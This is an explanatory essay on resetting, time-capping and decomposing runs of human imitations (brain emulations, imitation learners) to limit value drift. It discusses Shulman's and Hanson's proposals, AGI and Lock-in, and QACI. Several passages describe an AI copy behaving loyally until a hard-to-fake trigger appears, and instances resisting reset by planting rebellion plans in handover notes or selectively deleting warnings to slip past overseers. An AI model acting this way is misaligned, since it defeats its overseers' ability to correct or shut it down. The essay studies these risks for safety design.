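# Short-lived instances and periodic resets as protection against drift in human imitations

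## How a human imitation can drift, and three ways to limit its working time

A human imitation is a computer system built to do what one particular person would do. AI safety researchers are interested in such systems because an imitation would start with a person's values, so nobody would have to write those values down. The worry is that the values could change over time, because people change as they live and software can run for far longer than anyone has lived. One proposed protection is to keep each run short by stopping the imitation after a set amount of work, restarting it from a saved copy, or splitting a long job across many brief runs. Nobody can yet test this on a real human imitation, so the evidence has to come from argument and from observing people and language models.

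### Two ways to build one

An emulation is a human imitation made by copying a brain's structure into software. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the aim as a model that matches the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Building one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a way to run the model together with a body. Human emulation is a long way off. No method has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of an organism's neurons at once in any species. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

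The other route is to learn from a person's behaviour without examining their brain. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter treat this as a prediction problem in which the system predicts what the human would do in a given situation and then does it. Today's chatbots are related to this idea but are not examples of it. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, developers train them on almost all written text rather than on a single human, so there is no one person for them to drift away from.

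The two routes can also be combined. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls simulations of brain and body that learn from both brain recordings and behaviour "embodied digital twins". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years. Whether this is feasible or useful is still an open question.

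The reason to trust any of these systems is that an agent that imitates aligned humans well enough should be aligned too, where aligned humans are those whose aims we want the agent to have (*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018). Cohen and Hutter apply this to extinction, arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a terrible imitation, easy to tell apart from a human.

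That argument depends on a comparison with what humans do. We can make that comparison for an afternoon's work but not for a run of several thousand years, because no human has ever been in that position and so there is no record of what a person would do.

### Why anyone would run an imitation for so long

According to the 2018 paper on reward modeling, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and imitators that beat humans typically do so by acting faster and more reliably. Anyone who wants more from a human imitation than the human could deliver will therefore be tempted to run it fast, for a long time, or in many copies.

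Running an imitation faster is equivalent to running it for longer when we measure subjective time, which is time as the imitation experiences it. An emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain experiences 80,000 hours in an eight-hour day, which is about forty years of full-time work.

The LessWrong post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes how someone could break an emulation's loyalty to its original, by running it that same 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. The post is otherwise optimistic, arguing that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from. But it also predicts that an emulation will drift from the original's state of mind over time unless someone takes countermeasures. People outside may be slow to notice the drift since, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* warns, we may not be able to reason about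 simulations that run much faster than we do.

Drift is change in an imitation's values or dispositions away from those the person had when copied. An emulation would presumably drift as people do, through experience. A learned imitation can also drift because its work may take it into situations unlike anything in its training data. Its predictions of the person are worse there, and each odd action helps create the next odd situation.

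Drift is not bad by definition. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one reader argued that a fast copy would diverge quickly, since their own values had already shifted over ten years. The reply was that people usually endorse the way their values change. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already holds the new values, so their approval is little evidence that the change was good. The matter is simpler for someone who has to rely on an imitation. They had reasons to trust the original person, and the further the imitation moves from that person, the less those reasons apply.

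### The three designs

A *snapshot* is a stored state of an imitation that can be used to start any number of running copies. Each copy is an *instance*, and its work from start to finish is an *episode*.

**A cap on subjective working time** is the simplest protection. An instance works for, say, forty subjective hours and then stops. Running it faster doesn't give it more time to drift, because at 10,000 times normal speed it reaches the cap in 14.4 seconds. The cap doesn't specify what happens next, so the operators might archive the instance, hand its results to a human, or call the job done.

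**A restart from a fixed snapshot** fills that gap. The next worker is the same person at the same moment of their life, with no memory of the work so far. This *reset* ends the current instance and erases everything it learned except what it wrote down in *handover notes*, which can be text, code or files. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed an early version, in which emulations consent to deletion after a limited time so that their values cannot diverge. When the imitation is a language model, its working memory is its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), and emptying that window acts as a reset.

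Using **many brief episodes for one long task** differs from the other measures because it changes the work as well as the worker. It requires *decomposition*, dividing a task into parts that a worker can do without knowing the whole. The episodes can run at the same time. In HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined tree of copies of one person, each copy answers a question with the help of further copies.

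Suppose an imitation of one good engineer has to do a 10,000-hour audit of a bank's software. With only a cap, the engineer builds up an understanding of the code until the cap is reached, and that understanding is then lost. With restarts, a fresh copy of the engineer reads the notes and carries on, so the notes are the project's only memory. With decomposition, each copy checks one module and returns a verdict, so no copy needs to understand the whole system. However, somebody has to divide the audit into modules first, and a fault that appears only when two modules interact may fall outside every copy's task.

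The designs are easy to combine. The bank could cap every episode at eight hours, start each one from the same snapshot, and assign one module per episode. It could instead restart the engineer once per subjective year without dividing the work, which would preserve far more expertise but give the engineer far more opportunity to drift.

Shulman also describes a compromise: let the emulation learn what the job requires, then take a new snapshot and start the copies from there. The new snapshot keeps the learning, but also any drift that came with it. If the operators do this repeatedly, the short runs add up to one long run, and they lose the protection that comes from keeping the snapshot fixed.

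### What a reset leaves in place

A reset returns an imitation to its starting point, so it can't fix flaws that were there from the start. The scan may have gone wrong, or the training may have produced a poor predictor of how the person behaves under pressure. The person may also be a bad choice. Another commenter under the LessWrong post described meeting a charming and almost completely amoral chief executive, and argued that even a flawless copy of such a person would be dangerous.

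Resets can even make a flaw worse than it would be in a living person. People sometimes notice they have been wrong about something and grow out of it. An instance can notice too, but the reset at the end of the episode erases the discovery unless it was recorded in the notes.

A reset does not remove what one instance passes to the next through its notes. An instance that has changed during its eight hours can write that change into the notes as advice, a shift of emphasis or a plan, without intending to deceive. The next instance starts with the original values but spends its first half hour reading the changed instance's account of what matters.

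### A toy model of the trade-off

A small calculation can illustrate why it matters how short an episode is. It rests on two assumptions, and I know of no measurement behind either.

If an imitation's values drift at random, each hour adds a small change that is independent of earlier changes. These changes partly cancel, but their variances add. After T hours, the variance is T times that of a single hour, so the typical deviation is √T times that of a single hour. A 10,000-hour run therefore typically strays 100 times as far as a 1-hour run, and an 8-hour run strays about 2.8 times as far.

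Assume also that each episode loses half an hour to orientation, while the instance reads the notes and works out the state of the task. The wasted share is then 0.5 divided by T.

| Episode length (subjective hours) | Typical deviation at the end (1-hour run = 1) | Share lost to orientation | Hours needed for 10,000 hours of useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 8 | 2.8 | about 6% | about 10,670 |
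| 40 | 6.3 | about 1% | about 10,130 |
| 10,000 (one run, slightly extended) | 100 | about 0.005% | 10,000.5 |

Extending the working time from one hour to eight eliminates most of the waste and multiplies the drift by less than three, while extending it from eight hours to forty reduces the waste by only another five percentage points and more than doubles the drift. Based on these numbers, a limit of about one working day looks sensible.

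But the result depends heavily on the notes taking only half an hour to read. If the notes for a complicated project take six hours to absorb, an 8-hour episode spends three quarters of its time reading them, and a 1-hour episode ends before any work begins. Decomposition is attractive partly because a worker who needs only one module has less to read.

### Real drift may not wander

The square root holds only for aimless wandering without limits, and there is decent evidence that people don't change like that.

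Something seems to limit how far people drift. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, from 579,114 respondents. Earlier measurements predicted later ones less well as the gap between them grew, as we would expect from drift. But the review also found long-term stability, whereas under an unlimited random walk the correlation would keep falling towards zero. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people ranked as more important tended to be more stable. Both findings are encouraging for long runs of an emulation, but I would be careful with them. These people had families, jobs and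 neighbours throughout, and some of the stability may come from those surroundings, which an emulation alone on a server would lack.

Drift can also have a direction. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels, one of peace activists over 18 years and one of the general population over 26. All the values they tracked changed up to the age of 40. With age, people cared more about others and about security and tradition, and less about success and power. Steady change in one direction doesn't cancel, so the deviation grows in proportion to time: an 8-hour run strays 8 times as far as a 1-hour run, and a 10,000-hour run 10,000 times as far. Short episodes are then worth much more than the table suggests. (Eighteen years, incidentally, is less than sixteen hours on the clock for an emulation at 10,000 times normal speed. What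 the panels can't show is how far anyone's values move in a single day.)

Drift may also be sudden. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year panel study, lists causes of value change in adults proposed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. One is physical ageing, which an emulation might escape. The others are social upheavals, such as war or economic crisis, and personal events, such as becoming a parent or retiring. Waking up as a copy is presumably a comparable event, and every instance will go through it unless the snapshot was taken after the emulation learned that it was a copy.

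Suppose a sudden change of values happens once every 1,000 hours on average. A single 10,000-hour run would have about ten such changes, and each would last until the run ended. Doing the same work in 1-hour episodes would take 20,000 episodes, because orientation doubles the total hours. About twenty changes would occur, but each would last less than an hour. Resets therefore shorten sudden changes but don't prevent them, and they help little if an hour is enough to do the damage.

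Starting a fresh copy helps even less if something in the task causes the drift. If a document in the bank's files contains an argument that would turn this particular engineer against the bank, it would turn every fresh copy that reads it, because each copy is the same engineer reading the argument for the first time.

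## Emulated workers replaced from a saved state

A fresh copy of an emulation can start each day in a state that the operators have already tested, though any argument that would have won over the original would also win over the copy. Carl Shulman's 2010 paper describes a work routine for emulations based on this idea. The paper presents the routine as part of a prediction about economics and power. Shulman expected competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The routine doesn't depend on that prediction, and anyone with one emulation and some spare hardware could follow it.

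### Save, test, copy, delete

The operators save the emulation's state at regular intervals and choose the one in which it worked best. They start copies from that state solely to test them, using psychological examinations, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the copies prove loyal, the operators use that state for real work. They start a fresh copy for each short task, delete it when the task is done, and give its computing power to a fresh copy for the next task.

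An employer could test copies of an emulated worker in ways that aren't possible with people today. A bank that wants to know whether a cashier would steal could put copies of her through a thousand temptations, then hire a copy that remembers none of them. Because all the copies start with the same motives, what one does under test is evidence about the rest.

The short working life also makes the tests more informative. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an analysis of how institutions run by AI could keep their values for millions of years, notes that frequent resets let testers concentrate on shorter inputs. If a worker exists for only an hour, testers can run copies through a great many of the hours that worker might experience. To test a forty-year career the same way, they would have to run a copy through forty subjective years.

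### Two reasons to replace a worker

Shulman gives two reasons for the routine, and they can pull apart.

One is productivity. People work much worse when they are tired, distracted or bored, and not at all while asleep. His sources include a study of medical errors on long hospital shifts. He estimates that output might rise severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour if each goes to a copy at its peak.

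Replacing emulated workers from a saved state also keeps their values stable. Each copy stops before it has had time to change, so the operators can have any number of workers with the same known motives.

An operator who cares only about output will restore the most productive saved state and replace the worker when its output falls. Guarding against drift instead means restoring the most trusted state and replacing the worker before its values change, even if it is alert and just beginning to understand the problem. Both policies would replace a tired surgeon, but they conflict over an engineer who has finally understood how a bank's software fits together. A commercially motivated operator will keep that engineer running.

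Shulman proposes using saved states to keep values stable in jobs where trust matters more than expertise. A government could staff its police, army and bureaucracy with copies made from saved states, replacing each copy after a short period of work. Two countries that distrust each other could also contribute copies to a joint team of treaty inspectors, which would work inside a program whose code both countries can read. The team's messages to the outside would be public and too short to contain hidden information, and each inspector would have its own way to alert the world to a violation. The inspectors would regularly revert to their saved states. Each country could therefore let them inspect everything without fearing that the other would use what they learned in an attack.

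The inspectors are reset partly so that they forget. Limiting their messages to a few words also helps, because an instance that has changed can then do little through its notes. This arrangement suits work that ends in a verdict, but an engineer who can hand over only one public sentence can't get far with a large program.

### Hanson's spurs

The economist Robin Hanson expects short-lived copies to become common for commercial reasons alone. He calls them "spurs" in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations. A spur is created at the start of a workday and has ended or retired by the end of it. Hanson predicts that spurs will do most of the work, often in tasks of about an hour, and will cut costs by a factor of two or three, but that nobody will learn anything from the tasks they do.

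Fatigue explains little of that saving. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the book's figures: tiredness lowers mental performance by about 0.1 percent a minute, and rest restores about 1 percent a minute. After an hour, a worker is 6 percent below its peak, and its average over the hour is 3 percent below. Most of the factor of two or three must therefore come from the hours when an ordinary emulation isn't working. Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours per subjective day. If they rest and sleep for the other twelve at the same speed, each hour of work requires paying for two hours of hardware. A spur that starts just after waking avoids the extra expense because it ends before it needs to sleep.

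The review illustrates this with a surgeon who performs five operations a day and carries nothing over from one day to the next. The surgeon sleeps once, and the hospital saves the rested state. When a copy tires, it finishes its current operation and a rested copy takes the next patient. The hospital can repeat this for as many years as it likes.

Another arrangement in the review is much worse at preventing drift. A continuing emulation, the "trunk", takes a holiday every day. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them, so every copy remembers a life of leisure. But the trunk itself is never reset, so after ten years each new copy starts with ten years of experience that the original scan lacked.

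Hanson argues that even the trunk can't run forever. Brains, in his view, grow inflexible with experience, like other complex systems that adapt to their surroundings, so within a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, one subjective century takes about five weeks. In a later essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he compares this decay to ageing in animals, firms and software, and supposes that copies from fresh scans of young humans would replace the worn-out emulations. He also doubts forecasts of a mind that improves itself and keeps its values indefinitely, because they ignore such decay.

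If Hanson is right, resets keep a worker able to learn as well as loyal. But the only evidence for this claim is an analogy, and its account of software is open to dispute. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* gives Linux as a counterexample. Programmers have updated the operating system heavily since it ran on only one kind of home computer, and it is now far more flexible. Emulations could improve in the same way only if people can rework them part by part, and Hanson's own forecast assumes that brains are too complex for more than a limited set of tweaks.

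### A new snapshot after each lesson

An emulated worker who restarts from the same saved state every morning never becomes an expert, so Shulman would take a new snapshot once the emulation has learned the job. How much drift this allows depends on how often the operators take new snapshots.

Suppose the engineer in the 10,000-hour bank audit needs 400 hours to learn the code, and the operators then take a new snapshot and give each copy eight hours of work. If values wander at random, a copy ends its day having drifted about 20 times as far as a 1-hour run would, because √408 is about 20. One continuous run of the whole audit would drift 100 times as far as the 1-hour run. If the bank keeps changing its software and the operators retrain the latest snapshot for 40 hours on ten occasions, the final snapshot has 800 hours of experience, and a copy made from it ends its day having drifted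 about 28 times as far as the 1-hour run.

The drift depends on the hours of training in the line of snapshots, and the hours worked by deleted copies don't add to it. This helps because one well-trained state can supply a million workers, but it only slows the drift. After 240 rounds of retraining, the line has accumulated 10,000 hours of training, and the copies start as far from the original engineer as the single long run would have ended. If the drift has a steady direction, keeping training hours low matters even more.

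The operators do get a checkpoint, because all the change since the last snapshot passes through one saved state, which they can test before they copy it. If their tests catch only changes above a certain size, comparing each snapshot with the one before can let a change just below that size pass every time, and ten rounds can let in ten times as much. Comparing every snapshot with the first avoids this, because the tests then catch the total change once it exceeds that size.

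*AGI and Lock-in* similarly recommends having less-informed versions of a system supervise and test the better-informed ones. For research and engineering, it proposes experimenting to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a needed skill, then testing the result. Supervisors who spend far less time on the problem would approve each new insight or design. This is sensible, but the untrained engineer may not be able to tell whether the trained one has become disloyal or has merely understood something, since somebody who has spent 400 hours on the code should disagree with a newcomer fairly often.

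Choosing which snapshots to copy can shift workers' values in a particular direction. Shulman suggests teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keeping those that perform best as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. If "best" means most productive, any change in values that makes a worker more productive will spread along with the skill. He warns that competition could force everyone to adopt alterations that raise output at the risk of insanity or changed values.

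### One flaw in every copy

Testing a single state thoroughly takes less work than testing a thousand people, but it concentrates the risk. Suppose one person in a hundred has a serious flaw that the tests miss. Among a thousand ordinary employees, about ten will have it, and the other 990 may notice what those ten are doing. A thousand copies of one person will almost certainly all be fine or all be flawed. The expected number of flawed workers is ten in both cases, but with the copies there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are flawed and nobody is left to raise the alarm.

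*AGI and Lock-in* proposes giving the same decision to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. This removes drift that is effectively random, but it doesn't remove a flaw in the snapshot, because most of the copies would share it.

Some flaws are also hard to find by testing. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. Any emulation in an unusual situation will then suspect a test and behave especially loyally. This deterrent works only if every real opportunity for disloyalty looks like something the testers could have staged. The exception described in the lock-in paper is an input that is easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factored. A disloyal emulation could behave perfectly until it saw such an input. The paper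 proposes supervising the system whenever one appears and looking for bad intentions in its internal computations.

A person probably wouldn't wait for a factorisation before becoming dishonest, but might well stay honest only until the sum of money was large enough or a particular relative was in trouble. Every copy would be swayed by the same sum, or by trouble involving the same relative.

### Hanson's objections to the plan

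In October 2011 Hanson replied to the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that emulations need shared values to work together. People already cooperate through property rights, contracts and trade, and an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer cover its costs. Such an agreement would take much less devotion than membership of a superorganism.

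Hanson's answer works well against an argument about economic efficiency, which is mostly what he was addressing, but it is weaker against a worry about drift. A contract will only restrain a worker whose values have changed if someone trustworthy can enforce it. Shulman suggests using short-lived copies as police partly because trust has to come from enforcement.

Hanson argued that innovation suffers if a single central emulation allows only brief copies of itself. Copies that adapt to different tasks develop different skills, which may be hard to merge back into one mind, and the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. The same problem applies to the safety case. In the bank audit, one copy might learn the payments code and another the login system, and a snapshot would contain both skills only if one engineer had learned them in turn. The operators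 can keep a separate line of snapshots for each speciality, but then each line drifts in its own way and needs its own tests.

He also questioned whether values are like a small file that the operators can hold constant while the rest of the mind learns. When parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and detecting the differences could be expensive. Evolution and culture have already shaped people over a long time to be loyal to their teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He conceded that, at some efficient scale of training, all the workers in a range of jobs will be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that those workers will find it somewhat easier to agree.

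### Whether the worker will go quietly

The routine depends on the worker accepting that it will be ended. An emulation that wants to survive has a reason to hide, escape or bargain as its end approaches, and the operators would create that reason with every copy. Consent is therefore part of the safety mechanism as well as an ethical matter.

Shulman thinks that some people would consent sincerely. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection (links such as memory and intention between a person at one time and a person at another), not personal identity. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies.

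He acknowledges that the survey covers an easier case, in which the traveller's copy remembers everything up to departure. When the operators delete a worker at five o'clock, nobody afterwards remembers its day, and another copy of the person it was that morning continues. He suggests that on a view that stresses psychological similarity, this is no worse than waking with no memory of a night of drinking. The comparison gets weaker as the episodes get longer. Losing an evening is common, but a worker who restarts once per subjective year loses a year, including any friendships and discoveries made in it. Someone could reasonably accept hourly deletion but refuse annual deletion.

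Other workers might reject Parfit's view, believe that deletion is death, and still accept it for a cause. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies were there to take up her projects and commitments.

Hanson expects less drama, because emulations will think of an ended spur as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* was unconvinced. Each copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity, which he saw as a huge potential source of conflict. He added that a rebellious spur would have little chance to work out how to save itself, since it gets only the energy and computing time that its task needs. That is reassuring about the operators' safety, but it doesn't justify the practice. If the copy is a person who wants to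 live, ending it looks like killing.

Slate Star Codex observes that whether deletion is really death makes almost no difference to the outcome, because some emulations will believe that it isn't, and those will be the ones who volunteer. Operators could therefore find willing workers even if that belief were false, so the workers' willingness wouldn't show that it was true.

People willing to be reset may be the wrong people to copy. Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), asked why emulations wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics content to serve their employers without complaint. Such workers would be easy to reset, but they might be too willing to follow a bad order. Emulated soldiers raise a different worry. Shulman imagines a war in which a first strike wins but costs the attacker 90 percent of its population. People who value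 their own lives would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism would regard it as ordinary deletion and replacement, so it would be readier to attack. The case for imitating humans rests on how humans usually behave, and a population chosen for indifference to its own death lacks one of the usual human reasons for caution.

Operators can limit drift without deleting an instance, as long as they stop it from working. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, suggests that temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly to save money. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so retirement costs little at first. A 10,000-hour job in eight-hour episodes produces 1,250 retirees, and at a thousandth of working speed, together they cost slightly more than one full-time worker. The cost continues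 for as long as they live and grows with every new job. Archiving the instances without running them would be cheaper still, though a worker might not see much difference between being deleted and being archived indefinitely.

### Who decides when to replace the snapshot

Shulman writes that a police force of copies that never change their minds, perhaps one for every other resident, could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, uphold a liberal democracy, or create a permanent totalitarian state. Karnofsky extends the idea from officials to everyone. Whoever controls the virtual environment of a community of digital people could program it to reset, inhabitants included, whenever a different leader or religion was about to prevail. He finds this disturbing, but notes that the same mechanism could permanently protect particular human rights.

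*AGI and Lock-in* lists four causes of changing goals in humans: altered biological conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Software can avoid hunger and ageing, and error correction can keep a stored mind exactly intact by repairing damaged data. But error correction doesn't stop a mind from changing as it processes new experiences, even when it is working as intended. If values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in people, learning about the world may shift them.

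An institution can counter drift in emulated workers by restoring them to an earlier saved state. When a new kind of decision comes up, it starts an untouched copy of the original mind and tells it only what it needs to know to judge. Since the briefing could sway the answer, the institution starts several copies, gives them the evidence in different orders, and has them compare their conclusions. Routine workers return to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allow, and workers that need long experience have supervisors with less of it. If an argument still unsettles every copy, the institution can stop exposing copies to it or, in the extreme case, halt all philosophy. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to remove, though this is less certain than the paper's claims about storing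 information.

Such an institution would lack a check on bad governments, which have often fallen because soldiers and security forces joined a rebellion or allowed one they could have stopped. An officer who is reset each morning to a state of tested loyalty has no time to develop the doubts that lead to such defections.

The paper acknowledges that its methods suppress every kind of change, including change that comes from reflection, which most people would want to keep. Its tests for drift show how hard it is to separate this kind of change from corruption. One test is whether an earlier version, given a fair summary of the later version's reasoning, would be confident that the later version had broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. For example, a police officer in 1950 might have believed firmly in the British law that made sex between men a crime, then come to oppose it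 over the next twenty years after meeting the people it harmed. His younger self might well have called that change corruption, and the test would then have given the same result.

The paper favors an institution that changes only through a few processes its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For emulated workers, that would mean a fixed snapshot and a rule about who may replace it. The copies would be badly placed to propose a replacement, because none would work long enough to find out what was wrong with the current snapshot.

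## One researcher restarted again and again with only written notes

Shulman's routine suits jobs that a worker can finish before its replacement starts, such as an operation or an inspection. Research can rarely be finished that quickly. If a problem takes a good scientist ten years and every instance lasts an hour, each instance after the first has to continue work that it doesn't remember starting. Two proposals accept the strictest form of this condition, in which one person is run repeatedly and only writing passes from each run to the next.

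### An ethical genius on a one-hour loop

In the simpler proposal, operators emulate a brilliant and unusually good scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein". They run the emulation at enormous speed and give it the mission of taking over the world and making it safe for people. After every subjective hour, they reset it to the original snapshot. Each instance can leave any information for the next one, but only as a virtual book or library.

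Even a researcher chosen for their goodness is reset, because many people in history began with good intentions and turned nasty once they had enough power. The emulation would also be alone, without equals, and possibly able to alter itself.

Instead of passing on written notes, the operators could edit the emulation's memory so that each instance woke up knowing its predecessors' results. One critic who raised this option asked why anyone would then bother with resets. The likely answer is that edited memories could carry drift with them, just as a new snapshot can. Someone who reads about a century of ruling the world, rather than remembering it, can still judge it from outside, though this isn't guaranteed, since books also change people's minds.

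Another critic asked how anyone could know that an hour is short enough. The reply was that nobody needs to know for certain, because an hour gives less room for drift than a thousand years, and stable, thoughtful people in calm surroundings seldom change their values in an hour. (The critic had misread the proposal as meaning an hour on the clock. At 10,000 times normal speed, that would be more than a year of subjective time.)

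The reply is right about a single hour, but a thousand years of work still takes nearly nine million hours. The operators are choosing between one very long run and about nine million short ones joined by notes. In each short run, the researcher has a small chance of going wrong and an opportunity to add something to the notes.

Critics also worried about isolation, since researchers depend on colleagues to see what they have missed. The suggested remedy was to reset a small community of scholars together. This would also speed up reading, because ten people can read ten times as many pages in an hour. But they would have to explain to each other what they had read, and the reset would erase those conversations.

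The most practical complaint was that an hour is too short to write down everything important. One participant suggested a subjective week instead, guessing that it wouldn't change anyone's personality too much. A week is 168 hours, so it produces about 13 times as much deviation as an hour under the random drift described earlier, and 168 times as much under steady drift.

### When the notes take an hour to read

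A longer episode gives an instance more time to write, but it doesn't stop the notes from growing. Suppose each instance runs for an hour, reads 250 words a minute, and adds 500 words to the notes. The tenth instance inherits 4,500 words and spends 18 minutes reading them. The thirtieth spends 58 minutes. The thirty-first inherits 15,000 words and spends its whole hour reading, so it and all later instances add nothing.

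The first thirty instances have a total of 15.5 hours for thinking and writing, and the operators never get more than that, however long they run the loop.

If each instance has a 40-hour working week and still writes 500 words for every hour of its episode, it adds 20,000 words, which take the next instance 80 minutes to read. After thirty instances, reading the notes again takes up the whole episode, but the total useful time rises to 620 hours. To get 20,000 hours of work, roughly ten years of a full-time job, each episode would have to last about 1,290 hours. One participant in the discussion pointed out that longer episodes also give an instance more time to decide that it doesn't want to be reset.

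Pruning the notes removes the limit on the number of instances. If the notes are kept to 3,750 words, each instance spends 15 minutes reading them and has 45 minutes left, however many instances came before. To add 500 words, an instance must then delete 500. If each instance did this at random, about half of any one instance's contribution would be gone after five handovers. In practice, instances would choose what to delete. This is better for the research, but it also lets a changed instance quietly influence its successors without writing anything false, for example by deleting a warning.

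An index lets an instance keep every entry and read only the ones it needs, by skimming a 20-word line for each 500-word entry. But the index grows too, and after 750 entries it takes the full hour to read. A layered index solves that problem. If every page has 25 lines, each pointing to a more detailed page, an instance can find any of 390,625 entries by reading four pages. Reading those pages takes eight minutes, and reading the entry takes two.

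A new instance has trouble knowing which entries to open. A scientist who carries a whole project in her head may notice that a failed experiment from March explains a strange result from October. An instance has no reason to open both entries unless an earlier instance has already linked them. The operators could assign instances to compare entries in pairs. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs, and at ten minutes a pair, checking them all would take about 83,000 subjective hours. At 10,000 times normal speed, that is a little over eight hours of real time. Very fast emulations can therefore use very inefficient methods, provided that the work splits into pieces small enough for someone who has just arrived.

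Some work may not split into one-hour pieces linked by notes. A person can read 15,000 words of prose in an hour, but can't absorb 15,000 words of unfamiliar mathematics in that time. If a field takes five years of study to understand, a chain of one-hour instances never contains anyone who understands it, however many instances there are.

### An instance that doesn't want to be reset

Even an imitation of Gandhi might come to resent being restarted every hour. An instance that resented this could use the notes to pass later instances a plan for preventing future resets.

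The obvious defence is to choose someone who accepts the arrangement and will keep accepting it for at least an hour. One person who said they would volunteer wanted some shorter trial runs first, and wanted to be in a good mood when the operators took the snapshot. The mood matters because every instance will start in it. Another participant recommended someone with a Buddhist understanding of impermanence, who would find the resets less frightening.

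Choosing the researcher well makes refusal unlikely in any given hour, but the loop runs for many hours. If each instance lasts one subjective hour and one in 10,000 turns against the resets, an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed would produce about one such instance every hour of real time.

Such an instance could use its notes to openly urge the next one to rebel. This might fail, because the next instance is once again willing to be reset. But the next instance has good reason to trust the notes, since the same person wrote them, and the writer knows which arguments will work. The writer could also hide the plan inside the project, for example by recommending a new piece of equipment and giving sensible reasons for it. Later instances could then carry out the plan without sharing its purpose.

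These readers are all copies of one person, so what convinces one of them to go along with a plot will probably convince nearly all of them. A plot that had to persuade a long line of strangers would usually fail. If each stranger had an independent 90 percent chance of going along with it, the chance that fifty in a row would do so would be about half a percent.

The operators could read the notes, but they would struggle to keep up. An emulation that runs at 10,000 times normal speed and writes 500 words per subjective hour produces five million words per real hour. More than 330 people would have to read continuously to get through everything once. Slowing the emulation down or shortening the notes would help, but it would also slow the research or leave the emulation with a poorer memory.

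### Leake's repeated week

Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes the second proposal, a way to give a powerful AI system a goal without first having to build an emulation or write down human values. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". The interval is a stretch of one person's past, and "counterfactual" means that the system has to work out what the person would have done if one thing had been different.

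Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a huge block of random data and shows it to the user. In reality she sees gibberish, so she has nothing to answer and launches the system. The system must then estimate what she would have written if the block had contained a message asking her which actions are good. Her answer would be a mathematical rule that scores each possible action, and the system looks for the action with the highest score.

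The random block works as an address. A sequence of several gigabytes is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that it can pick out one computer, in one room, at one time. Leake and Persson turn this idea into mathematics by considering pairs of computer programs. The first program, f, takes a complete description of the world at some moment and separates it into the block and everything else:

f(world) = (block, rest)

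The second program, g, puts the world back together with a different block of the same length:

g(new block, rest) = altered world

To qualify, f must be able to find the new block in the altered world. Many pairs of programs would pass this test in useless ways, so the mathematics gives more weight to simple pairs that run quickly and produce an altered world whose past closely resembles the real past. The aim is to change the contents of a file without changing the user, her house or her history.

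The system then has to find her answer in the future of that altered world. She marks it with a signature, a long string computed from the question and the answer, so that the system doesn't mistake an ordinary file for a reply. The search favours the earliest match, because a later one might come from someone else, or from another AI that has filled its surroundings with forged answers.

The interval has to be in the past for a similar reason. If the system could question the user in the present, it would have an incentive to manipulate her into giving whichever answer made its job easiest, but it can't influence a week that ended before it existed. It might still identify the wrong interval. *QACI the problem of blob location* distinguishes accidental errors, which produce garbled results, from errors caused by an agent that plants fake intervals for the system to find.

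Leake suggests an interval of about a week, which is a short time to decide what a superhuman machine should do. So the user's answer may be a formula that reruns the same week with a new message in the block. In the first run, she might write down her best ideas and the mistakes she has found in them. In the second, she starts the same week with the same memories, but finds those notes when she opens the file. The runs continue until one returns a final scoring rule, and nobody sets the number of runs in advance.

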